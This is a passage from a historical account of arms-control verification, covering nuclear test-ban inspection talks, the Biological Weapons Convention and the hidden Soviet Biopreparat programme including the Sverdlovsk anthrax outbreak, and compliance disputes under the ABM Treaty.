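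### Three inspections or seven

The argument over identification gradually became an argument over how many inspections to allow each year. At first the West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet Union wanted a small number set by political agreement. In February 1960 the United States proposed a compromise that would leave underground tests below magnitude 4.75 outside the treaty and allow about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow would accept the threshold if all sides also suspended the smaller tests. Any chance of agreeing on this compromise ended in May, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory.

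Inspection rules based on an event's estimated location and depth could exclude a real nuclear explosion. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed that inspectors could search only an area of 200 square kilometres around the estimated source, and that any event deeper than 60 km should be ruled out. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Seismic waves travelled through the local crust at different speeds from those analysts had assumed, so their location estimate was wrong by enough to put the real site outside the permitted search area. They also estimated the depth at about 130 km, when it was about 350 metres, so the Soviet rules would have classified the explosion as an earthquake. Analysts could correct for these errors once they knew the local geology, but they had no comparable data for much of the Soviet Union.

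Better earthquake records helped the case for a ban. American scientists had believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, but newer data lowered the estimate to about 40. By August 1962 they thought that only 10 to 15 events of that size a year would remain unidentified. The United States removed the threshold from its proposal and began to reduce the number of inspections it wanted.

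The two sides moved closer on the number of annual inspections but did not agree. In its 1961 draft, the United States had asked for 12 to 20 a year, while the Soviet Union had offered three. Khrushchev later withdrew that offer, then renewed it at two or three after the Cuban missile crisis. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* says he reportedly thought the United States would accept. Kennedy asked for eight to ten and eventually came down to seven.

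Seven inspections would have been more likely than three to include a secret test. Suppose there are 15 unidentified events in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. They have a 20% chance of visiting the test with three inspections and a 47% chance with seven. If three of the 15 events are secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one rises to 52% with three inspections and 88% with seven. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious events would do better. But they might also visit the right place and find nothing, and a small or muffled test might never appear on the list of unidentified events.

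Seven inspections would have been noticeably better than three, but three might still have deterred a state that needed several tests and feared being caught once. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise. According to the National Academies, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev apparently felt secure enough at home to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, while Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with colleagues getting them to agree to three.

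Even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, they might not have reached a treaty. They had not settled how an inspection would work, and the Soviet Union would have had to allow much more access than it had so far accepted. They also disagreed about how many unmanned seismic stations ("black boxes") would replace the foreign-staffed posts. Moscow offered to host three, and the United States had asked for eight to ten. The Soviet government believed that the West would use inspections for spying. This is an example of the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between what the inspecting side needs to see and what the other side can safely reveal.

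### The treaty of 1963

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time he did not insist that underground testing stop too. The negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, working from a draft the West had proposed the year before. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed on 5 August and took effect in October.

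The treaty allowed underground tests provided that they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's territory. Other states could check compliance with this limit because they could collect debris without entering the country. The treaty provided for no inspections, control posts or international organisation, and each side relied on its national technical means.

The treaty dealt with the fallout that had made testing so unpopular. That removed much of the pressure for a complete ban, while designers could continue testing underground. In return for supporting the treaty, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded an extensive programme of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The head of Los Alamos supported it on condition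 that the government committed to a vigorous underground programme.

The treaty did make some research harder. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, opposed it, arguing that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of nuclear weapons. But over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain weapons development, at least by the superpowers. France and China did not sign, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

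Those underground tests gave seismologists the data that the negotiators had lacked. After Hardtack II, the United States also spent heavily on seismology and paid for a network of about 125 standard stations around the world. A later study found that depth or an offshore location was enough to identify 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above as earthquakes, and that comparing surface and body waves identified the rest. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The network proposed at Geneva, which was never built, would have done about ten times better than that standard.

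## 1969–1992: The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme it did not detect

Every nuclear test sent out a signal that seismologists could study, even if they disagreed about how well they could read it. Research on biological weapons, which use disease-causing microbes or toxins (poisons made by living things), gives outsiders much less to detect, because scientists can do most of it indoors with the equipment of an ordinary medical institute. In 1972 states nevertheless agreed to ban these weapons entirely, with no routine way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme.

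### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, including those meant to incapacitate rather than kill. It would dispose of its stocks and confine its biological research to "defensive measures such as immunization and safety measures" (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969).

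Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, describe several pressures behind the decision. The American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism at home and abroad. Nixon's science advisers thought that biological weapons acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and deteriorated in storage. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas poorer states might find biological weapons an affordable substitute. The CIA had reported in 1964 that there were few obstacles to their acquiring some capability. By 1969, however, the US Army had concluded from its trials that a large-scale biological attack would work.

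The secret order of the same day was looser than the public statement. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) limited the programme to defensive research and development, but said that this "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" needed to work out a defence. The exception was reasonable, since someone designing a vaccine or a detector has to know what an attack might look like, but it also let a defensive laboratory do some of the same experiments as an offensive one.

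A committee of senior American officials reviewed their own government's programme every year. Irwin (1971), in *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, promised the president another report that November. Nixon relied on his intelligence agencies to watch other countries.

The United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971. The press covered this widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. In a later interview that Bidgood and Revill cite, Sergei Rogov, the head of a Russian research institute, said the Soviet military of the time would not have believed American assurances, whatever the United States did to prove them.

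### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain had proposed a treaty four months before Nixon's announcement. Its draft of 10 July 1969, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), banned the production of biological agents that had no peaceful justification. It also required states "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of that kind. The draft therefore limited research itself, based on the researcher's aim. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed in 1972, differed from the draft in several ways.

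| | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Banned if aimed at prohibited production | Not named |
| Development | Not named | Banned |
| Production | Banned | Banned |
| Toxins | Not covered | Covered |
| Use in war | Banned outright | Left mainly to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 |
| Complaints that a state had used the weapons | The UN Secretary-General investigates without delay | The Security Council may investigate |
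| Other complaints | The Security Council may request an investigation | The Security Council may investigate |

The ban on development covered some of what the British clause would have covered. Designing and testing a germ bomb is development, while studying how a disease spreads through the air is research, even if the same ministry pays for both. The Convention does not define the boundary between the two.

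The United States had a reason to want the research clause removed from the British draft. Nixon's government had just reserved the right to study the offensive side of biological agents, and under the clause other states could have asked about the purpose of that research. Nixon supported the draft's "principles and objectives" but wanted to clarify particular provisions, and instructions to American diplomats listed the conduct of biological research as one of the problems.

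The clause disappeared when the negotiators adopted a different base text. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 it submitted a separate biological draft that banned development, production and stockpiling. The British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the final text "stems directly from a Soviet redraft" (Hansard, 1971). The United States and the Soviet bloc submitted identical versions on 5 August, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). Bidgood and Revill say that by then the two superpowers had considerably weakened the British proposal in private talks, apparently because they wanted to get on with more important negotiations over nuclear arms.

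Britain does not seem to have pushed hard for the clause. Godber told Parliament that the main British effort in 1971 had been to get the use of biological weapons covered. When he listed the main differences between the two texts, he mentioned use and the complaints procedure but not research. The American exemption is a plausible reason for the omission, but British priorities probably mattered too.

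The British draft had no routine inspections either. When a member of Parliament asked for them, the minister George Thomson replied that inspection would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states", and that even then it could not guarantee that nobody was producing agents in secret (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*). In Coe and Vaynman's terms, states would not tolerate enough access to make cheating unattractive.

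They signed anyway. The risk to the United States was small because it had already given up its biological weapons unilaterally and kept its nuclear arsenal in case another country cheated. The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. By the beginning of 2026, it had 189 parties, according to CBW Events.

### The test of purpose

Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other ...". It does not ban any microbe by name. Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease, such as vaccination, and protective purposes include work on masks and detectors. A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

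Article I allows a vaccine factory to grow the anthrax bacterium but bans growing it to fill a bomb, and the same rule covers microbes that were unknown in 1972. A list of forbidden microbes would have stopped medical research on them and missed any dangerous agent discovered later.

The disadvantage is that examining a microbe does not show what it is for. Type and quantity provide some evidence. A country that makes a hundred times as much of an agent as its vaccine programme could use would need to explain the excess. But the Convention sets no quantities, and *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the treaty does not define the prohibited items. The Allied list of chemicals for occupied Germany had at least given inspectors some figures to check against.

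Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, asked whether outsiders could work out the purpose of a piece of research. Some eminent scientists had said no. The physicist Samuel Allison doubted that even a conscientious military governor could apply the ban on military research in occupied Germany. John von Neumann, the mathematician and government adviser, thought that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate for more than a few years. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, by contrast, had said that during the war it was fairly easy to tell where Germany's secret atomic research was heading from German scientists' publications alone.

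Leitenberg suggested that Peierls had succeeded because he began with an assumption about what the Germans were trying to do, while Allison and von Neumann were speaking about research in general. He concluded that people can distinguish research aims more often than they think, but only if they make assumptions about the government's intentions. He admitted that this weakens the conclusion, because those intentions are part of what the investigator wants to find out.

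Leitenberg also did not accept open publication as proof of innocence. In 1968 the biochemist Ernst Chain had defended university projects funded by Britain's biological laboratory at Porton Down. He said they were sound fundamental science, free to be published, with little or no relation to warfare. Leitenberg agreed about the science but replied that some of the projects were also exactly what chemical and biological weapons research consists of.

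### Consultation and complaints

Article V requires the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. If that fails, Article VI lets a state that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, and every party promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

A state that suspects a secret laboratory will often lack evidence until somebody has gone inside. Any permanent member of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could also veto an investigation. The British draft would have avoided the veto only for complaints about use, which the Secretary-General could have investigated on his own authority. For complaints about production or research, he would have needed a request from the Council, which the Soviet Union could still have blocked.

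No state lodged a complaint under Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused Ukraine and the United States. A consultative meeting under Article V had already failed to settle the matter because the parties could not agree on whether the allegations had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022).

### A weapons programme inside a civilian industry

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, mostly in military institutes. In 1973 and 1974, shortly after it signed the Convention, its leaders created a second network called Biopreparat. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organisation for biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, and it did make vaccines and medicines. But the defence ministry set and funded its weapons work, and military officers held many of the senior posts.

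Biopreparat ran research institutes, design offices and factories. Some of the factories produced civilian goods in peacetime but could switch to weapons if war approached, so the state did not need a large permanent stockpile that others might find. The defence ministry kept its own laboratories. Other parts of the programme belonged to the agriculture and health ministries and the Academy of Sciences, and many people working in those parts knew only about their own work.

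The most quoted figures for the Soviet programme's size come from Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director before he emigrated. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he estimated that the programme employed more than 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat, which had some 40 sites. These are one insider's estimates and include support staff and people who worked partly on civilian products. Even a much lower figure would make it by far the largest known biological weapons programme.

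### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners and had a military microbiology compound. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin while handling infected animals, and sometimes by eating their meat. Breathing in the spores causes a rarer and deadlier form. The route of infection was important because contaminated meat could cause intestinal anthrax, while many inhaled cases would suggest a cloud of spores.

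News reached the West through Soviet émigrés, and some early reports claimed a thousand deaths or more. In March 1980, during the Convention's first review conference in Geneva, the United States publicly asked the Soviet government for an explanation and said the outbreak raised questions about compliance. Moscow replied within days that people had eaten infected meat sold outside official channels. The United States did not believe this but never took the case to the Security Council.

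The Soviet account was believable at the time. Livestock in the region did get anthrax, and new human cases had kept appearing for about six weeks. Specialists generally expected inhaled anthrax to show itself within days, so the six weeks of cases seemed to fit a contaminated meat supply better than a single cloud. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons and advised the CIA on the outbreak, found the explanation plausible. He questioned Soviet physicians in Moscow in 1986 and helped bring some of them to the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, with 64 deaths, and persuaded several of the American scientists who heard them.

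All this evidence came from the government under suspicion. No independent scientist had been to the city, spoken to the families or examined tissue from the dead. The visiting physicians' medical account was coherent, but the Americans had no way to learn what it omitted.

New evidence emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept samples and notes from their autopsies even though the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated hospital records. In 1993 they and two colleagues published findings from 42 of the dead. The damage was concentrated in the lymph nodes of the chest and the tissue around them, as it would be if the victims had inhaled the spores.

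By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had acknowledged in a May 1992 newspaper interview that military work was responsible for the outbreak. He was well placed to know, since he had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. But he gave few details, and some Russian officials continued to blame contaminated meat.

Meselson himself led the investigation that disproved it. He and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* in *Science* in 1994. They worked from an official list of the dead, compiled so that their families could be compensated, and added hospital documents, gravestones and interviews with relatives and survivors. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, far fewer than early rumours had suggested.

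They then mapped where the patients had been in the days before the outbreak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military compound to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres from the compound.

Meselson and his colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the compound into the air on Monday 2 April 1979. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew from the north that day, along the line of the strip, and did not on the other days around then. Some of the victims were reservists who had come into the area for a training course that began that Monday, so the release could not have been earlier. Contaminated meat would have reached people through shops and kitchens, so there is no reason why its victims should have been downwind of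 the compound. The six weeks of new cases also fit an airborne release, since experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease.

The study settled where the spores came from, but not what they were being used for at the compound. The team estimated that anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram might have been released (other researchers have argued for much more). A laboratory testing vaccines could conceivably lose that little. Whether work violates Article I depends on its purpose, so establishing a violation also required Yeltsin's admission and testimony from people inside the programme.

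### What the defectors knew

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a visit to France. He told British intelligence that his institute and the rest of Biopreparat were working on weapons. Western governments had suspected the military sites for years but had badly underestimated the size of the programme's civilian side.

Satellites had detected the Soviet programme's buildings, which were large and often fenced, but a photograph of a microbiology institute does not show whether the staff are working on a vaccine or a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) had already conceded this, calling peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable".

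Leitenberg quotes a 1964 study for the American disarmament agency that helps to explain why Pasechnik's account made so much difference. The study looked at the signs that had been available before the atomic bomb and the first Soviet satellite. It found plenty, mostly in published science, but analysts could recognise them only if they had already thought of what they pointed to. Pasechnik gave analysts something specific to look for in material they already had.

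Alibek left for the United States in 1992. He had helped to run the whole organisation, so he could describe how the institutes, factories and ministries fitted together and what Moscow had told them to say to foreigners. He had reasons to make his knowledge sound important, and specialists still dispute some of his claims, particularly those about work he had only heard of. But other evidence supports the outline of his account. It agrees with Pasechnik's account and Yeltsin's admissions, and American visitors later saw the large production plant that Alibek had once run in Kazakhstan.

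Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised Pasechnik's information privately with Mikhail Gorbachev instead of taking it to the Security Council. Gorbachev eventually agreed to let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992, and a separate agreement that September provided for reciprocal visits.

### Would inspectors have caught it?

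*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements to inform the governance of AI, attributes the failure to detect the Soviet programme partly to the Convention's lack of verification and its reliance on what states said about themselves. The Sverdlovsk outbreak supports this view. The autopsies, the patients' addresses and the wind records all existed in 1979, and a few doctors with free access to the city could probably have rejected the Soviet claim that tainted meat was the cause within weeks, but it took fifteen years because outsiders could not get in.

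The size of the programme supports them too. A network of dozens of sites, some able to produce agents by the tonne, would have been hard to explain to inspectors who visited regularly and asked what each factory made and who bought it. Inspections might also have discouraged Soviet leaders from building on that scale.

Thomson took the opposite view, that inspectors would have intruded a great deal and still guaranteed nothing. The visits of January 1991 are the best evidence, and they give some support to both views. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later wrote that the hosts kept them out of some laboratories on the pretext of quarantine and argued over access to a chamber for explosive tests. At another institute, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, and their superiors then denied it. The visitors left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme,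 but the Soviet government went on denying everything. The visitors had also come with information from Pasechnik, a defector, and inspectors without such information might have accepted the claim of quarantine.

How much inspectors learn depends on what they find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think there is a 10% chance that an institute works on weapons, which is odds of 1 to 9. If they find sealed laboratories and large culture tanks, which 90% of weapons institutes and 60% of comparable civilian ones have, the odds rise by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, and the chance rises to only about 14%. If they instead find a chamber for explosive tests, which half of weapons institutes but only 1% of civilian ones have, the odds rise by a factor of 50, and the chance rises to about 85%.

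The exception for defensive research weakens that second clue. If 10% of lawful institutes had such a chamber because they studied attacks to defend against them, finding one would raise the chance to only about 36%. Nixon's memorandum had allowed the United States to continue such research, and the Convention let every other party claim the same exception.

Regular inspections would probably have exposed the factories and the test chambers, or forced the Soviet Union to do without them. The laboratory research would have been much easier to pass off as medical work. A state that kept to a few small research teams and put off production until a war might well have passed every inspection.

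## 1972–2002: The ABM Treaty's ban on developing and testing missile defences

On 26 May 1972, six weeks after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, US President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty. It limited the development of anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which destroy long-range missiles or their warheads in flight. The Convention had made the legality of research depend on its purpose, which satellites could not detect. The ABM Treaty's negotiators instead tried to set the limit at a stage of the work that outsiders could see.

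Each government feared that the other's defences might stop its missiles and force it to build more. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences reduced "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", as the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* recounts. The treaty let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States shut down its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976.

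These ceilings would have given little security if one side could quietly perfect a nationwide defence and then build it in a few months. The negotiators wanted such a "breakout" to take years of visible work, so they restricted development and testing as well as deployment.

### What the treaty banned

In Article V, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile on land. Both could keep developing fixed land-based systems. A fixed site takes years to build in the open, whereas mobile launchers could leave a factory in large numbers and spread across the country, and weapons in orbit would cover the whole country. Article V also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, since either would have undermined the limit of 100 launchers.

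Article IV allowed tests of fixed systems only at "current or additionally agreed" test ranges, with no more than 15 launchers across all ranges. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), issued with the treaty, record an exchange about where these ranges were. The American delegation named two of its own, in New Mexico and on Kwajalein Atoll, and one Soviet range, near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation did not confirm the list and replied that national technical means were enough to identify the ranges. In 1975 the Soviet Union moved an ABM radar to the Kamchatka peninsula and said that the site was also a test range. The disagreement led to another agreement on how to designate ranges.

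Article VI covered equipment built for other purposes, such as anti-aircraft missiles and radars, that might also work against ballistic missiles. Each side promised not to give such equipment that capability and not to test it "in an ABM mode". The article also allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because radars there can detect incoming missiles but are badly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

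With certain exceptions, the negotiators banned large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once, if their average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna would reach the limit at 30 kilowatts. Satellites could photograph the antenna, but the power was harder to judge until the radar was operating.

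Agreed Statement D covered future technologies. If either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments would discuss specific limits and add them to the treaty by amendment. The obvious candidates were lasers and particle beams. Most people took the statement to mean that neither side could deploy such weapons until both had agreed on the limits.

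Article XII made national technical means the only method of verification and barred each party from interfering with the other's. The treaty did not provide for inspections.

### Where development began

The treaty did not limit research, and it did not define "develop". During the Senate hearings of 1972, Senator Henry Jackson asked what the word covered. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, answered in writing that the ban began when field testing started on a prototype or a "breadboard model", a rough working assembly for trying out a design. Earlier work, including laboratory tests, was allowed.

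Smith said verification was an important reason for starting the ban at field testing. National technical means could not reliably monitor work inside a laboratory, so each government would have had to trust the other to obey a ban on it. A field test might show up on satellite photographs or radar.

This definition made a researcher's intentions irrelevant during the early work. An engineer could build a laser indoors, fire it at a piece of missile casing and openly say it was meant for a satellite. The work became illegal only when a prototype left the laboratory for a test in space. The drawback was that each side could lawfully do much of the work on a banned weapon before reaching the limit.

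The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but the definition of "develop" was less secure. Smith told the Senate that the Soviet side understood the word as the Americans did, though the negotiators never wrote a formal agreed definition. The Russian text, which has equal authority, uses a verb closer to "create" than "develop".

### The commission and the SA-5 radar

Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could question each other about compliance and settle ambiguities. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and experts. They met in private every spring and autumn, and at other times if both commissioners agreed. The commission could not rule that a government had violated the treaty, so it could resolve a complaint only if both governments wanted it to.

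In one early complaint, the United States said the Soviet Union appeared to be building new missile silos, which a companion agreement on offensive weapons forbade. Soviet officials said the structures were underground command posts. They eventually laid out the components in the open so that American satellites could photograph them, and the United States accepted the explanation.

In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence observed a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, operating at Sary Shagan during ABM tests. If the Soviet Union was developing the radar to track ballistic missiles, it might be able to turn its many air-defence sites into the beginnings of a nationwide ABM system. But test ranges also use radars to keep aircraft away and to record tests, which made this case harder to judge.

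The United States had tried to define "tested in an ABM mode" before the treaty was signed. In a statement of 7 April 1972, it said that a radar would meet the definition if it made measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range, unless the purpose was range safety or instrumentation. The Soviet Union never accepted this statement as binding. Even under the American definition, someone would have had to determine whether the SA-5 radar was being used for range safety or instrumentation.

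The United States raised the matter in the commission, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode". The text was classified, but American officials described its main provisions. A radar counted as tested in an ABM mode only if it guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. The two sides also promised not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same time on the same range.

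The Soviet Union later used air-defence radars at Sary Shagan in somewhat different ways, which led to another understanding in 1985. This understanding exempted radars that were tracking aircraft for safety or defending the range, but required a report and an explanation each time. In February 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush still said that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban on such tests. The administration was using the American definition of 1972, and acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the definition both countries had accepted in 1978.

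American intelligence had detected the radar's operations, so the failure lay in the treaty's definitions. The commission fixed much of the problem, but only after the activity had begun. An American review in 1978 judged that the tests had not given the SA-5 an ABM capability, which would have required much more testing of a different kind and visible changes to the rest of the system.

Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, said in 1985 that the commission had failed to resolve any significant compliance issue. His complaint seems too harsh given the SA-5 case, but it fits the next case better.

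### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In mid-1983, American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood about 740 km from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. It looked much like eight other new Soviet early-warning radars, but Article VI required such radars to stand on the country's edge and face outward.

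The United States raised the radar in the commission that autumn. The Soviet Union answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. The United States pointed out that the site filled a large gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and that the radar's design and direction made little sense for tracking satellites. A radar of this kind could do some of both jobs, so the Soviet Union could use the exception for space tracking to defend it.

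For several years Moscow tried to trade the radar for concessions. In October 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States gave up new early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which also raised treaty questions because they were outside American territory. In September 1987 it let a team from the US Congress visit Krasnoyarsk. The team found unfinished and rather shoddy buildings, with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast. The next month Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, halted construction.

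The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. In October the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was, "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM Treaty".

The radar was probably never meant to direct a missile defence. It was designed to operate at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern ABM radars. That frequency suited long-range warning but made tracking less accurate and the radar easy to blind with nuclear explosions. The most likely explanation for its location is cost, since covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia. Many Soviet officials later said the decision had been a mistake, made without the leadership fully understanding what it meant for the treaty.

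Satellites found the radar years before it could have worked, early enough for the United States to respond if it had been part of a nationwide defence. The rule about location was also fairly clear. But the Soviet government took six years to admit the violation, and the commission had no way to force an answer. Better satellites or a better definition would not necessarily have shortened the delay.

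### The laser at Sary Shagan

The Krasnoyarsk radar was an enormous building, and American intelligence could see which way it faced. Equipment indoors was much harder to assess. For years the Defense Department described a laser at Sary Shagan as probably able to attack satellites, although the CIA reportedly had doubts. The laser's building used about five megawatts of electricity and had a 1.5-metre-wide mirror system for directing a beam.

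In July 1989 Soviet officials let a group of Americans inside the laser facility at Sary Shagan. They found a 20-kilowatt carbon-dioxide laser and a set of much weaker ruby lasers. The largest American weapon laser then had about 100 times the power of the carbon-dioxide laser, and even that had very limited use against satellites. The facility's mirrors had no cooling, so they could not have handled a powerful beam. Soviet scientists said they used the equipment to track aircraft and had so far failed to track satellites.

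American intelligence had correctly identified a major laser site but greatly overestimated what was in it. Analysts could measure the electricity supply and the size of the optics from outside, but not the strength of the beam. The treaty allowed research on fixed lasers, but if it had banned lasers above a certain power, the United States might well have accused the Soviet Union of a violation that had not happened.

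We cannot judge every Soviet laboratory from one visit. In August 1989 another American group saw a far more powerful laser, of one megawatt, at Troitsk, near Moscow, but it had no equipment for aiming the beam at a distant target. A working weapon would have needed that equipment and then tests against moving targets, which would have been much harder to hide.

### Sofaer's broad reading

By then the main dispute over the treaty was about American research. In March 1983 Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them for use in space. Article V seemed to allow this work only inside the laboratory.

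On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty allowed more testing than people had thought. He was relying on a study that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had completed in about two and a half weeks. Sofaer had consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze, who was by then advising Reagan.

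The dispute was over what Article V meant by "ABM systems or components". Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", followed by the words "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer took the list as part of the definition. On his broad reading, Article V applied only to the technologies of 1972, so a laser in space was not an "ABM system" under the treaty.

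Sofaer also drew support from Agreed Statement D. If Article III already banned every deployment it did not expressly permit, it banned lasers too, and a separate statement about future inventions seemed unnecessary. The statement also referred to such systems being "created in the future", which suggested that either side could develop and test them. Sofaer concluded that the treaty let each side test new kinds of ABM weapon anywhere, including in space, but not deploy them without an amendment.

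He also cited the negotiations as evidence. The Soviet delegation had at first resisted the American proposal to cover future devices, and for months had wanted a definition based on specific technologies. If the Soviets had never agreed to the wider ban, the United States would be following a rule that did not bind the Soviet Union.

Supporters of SDI thought the treaty's text could support the broad reading. Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* called the treaty ambiguous about technologies investigated after ratification, but conceded that remarks by several American officials supported the stricter reading. Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* added a practical argument, that the broad reading would make research faster and cheaper. Remarks in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, introducing a study by the minority staff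 of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that the stricter reading would keep SDI in research indefinitely and eventually stifle it.

Eight days after McFarlane's broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said the administration considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep its tests within the older, narrow one. The Soviet Union called the broad reading a deliberate deceit.

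### The case for the narrow reading

On the narrow reading, Article II defines an ABM system by what it does, and the list gives the examples of 1972. Otherwise the word "currently" would add little. Agreed Statement D refers to future inventions as "ABM systems" and "components", the same words that Article V uses. It begins by referring to Article III, which permits only fixed systems on land, so "created in the future" can refer to lasers that either side had lawfully developed at a fixed site. The statement still had a purpose on this reading, because the negotiators had agreed on it before they settled the final wording of Article III, and it gave them a test for deciding when a new device mattered.

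The text alone probably does not settle the question. Article II later mentions the "components listed in paragraph 1", which fits Sofaer's closed list quite well. But the narrow reading makes better sense of the whole treaty, because the negotiators had little reason to ban one mobile radar while letting either side test any number of lasers in orbit.

Much of the secret negotiating record became public during the dispute. In August 1971 Nixon had instructed his delegation to seek a ban on all mobile ABM systems, including future types. He wanted to allow the development and testing of fixed lasers, because the United States was secretly working on them. The American draft therefore listed interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices" that performed the same functions.

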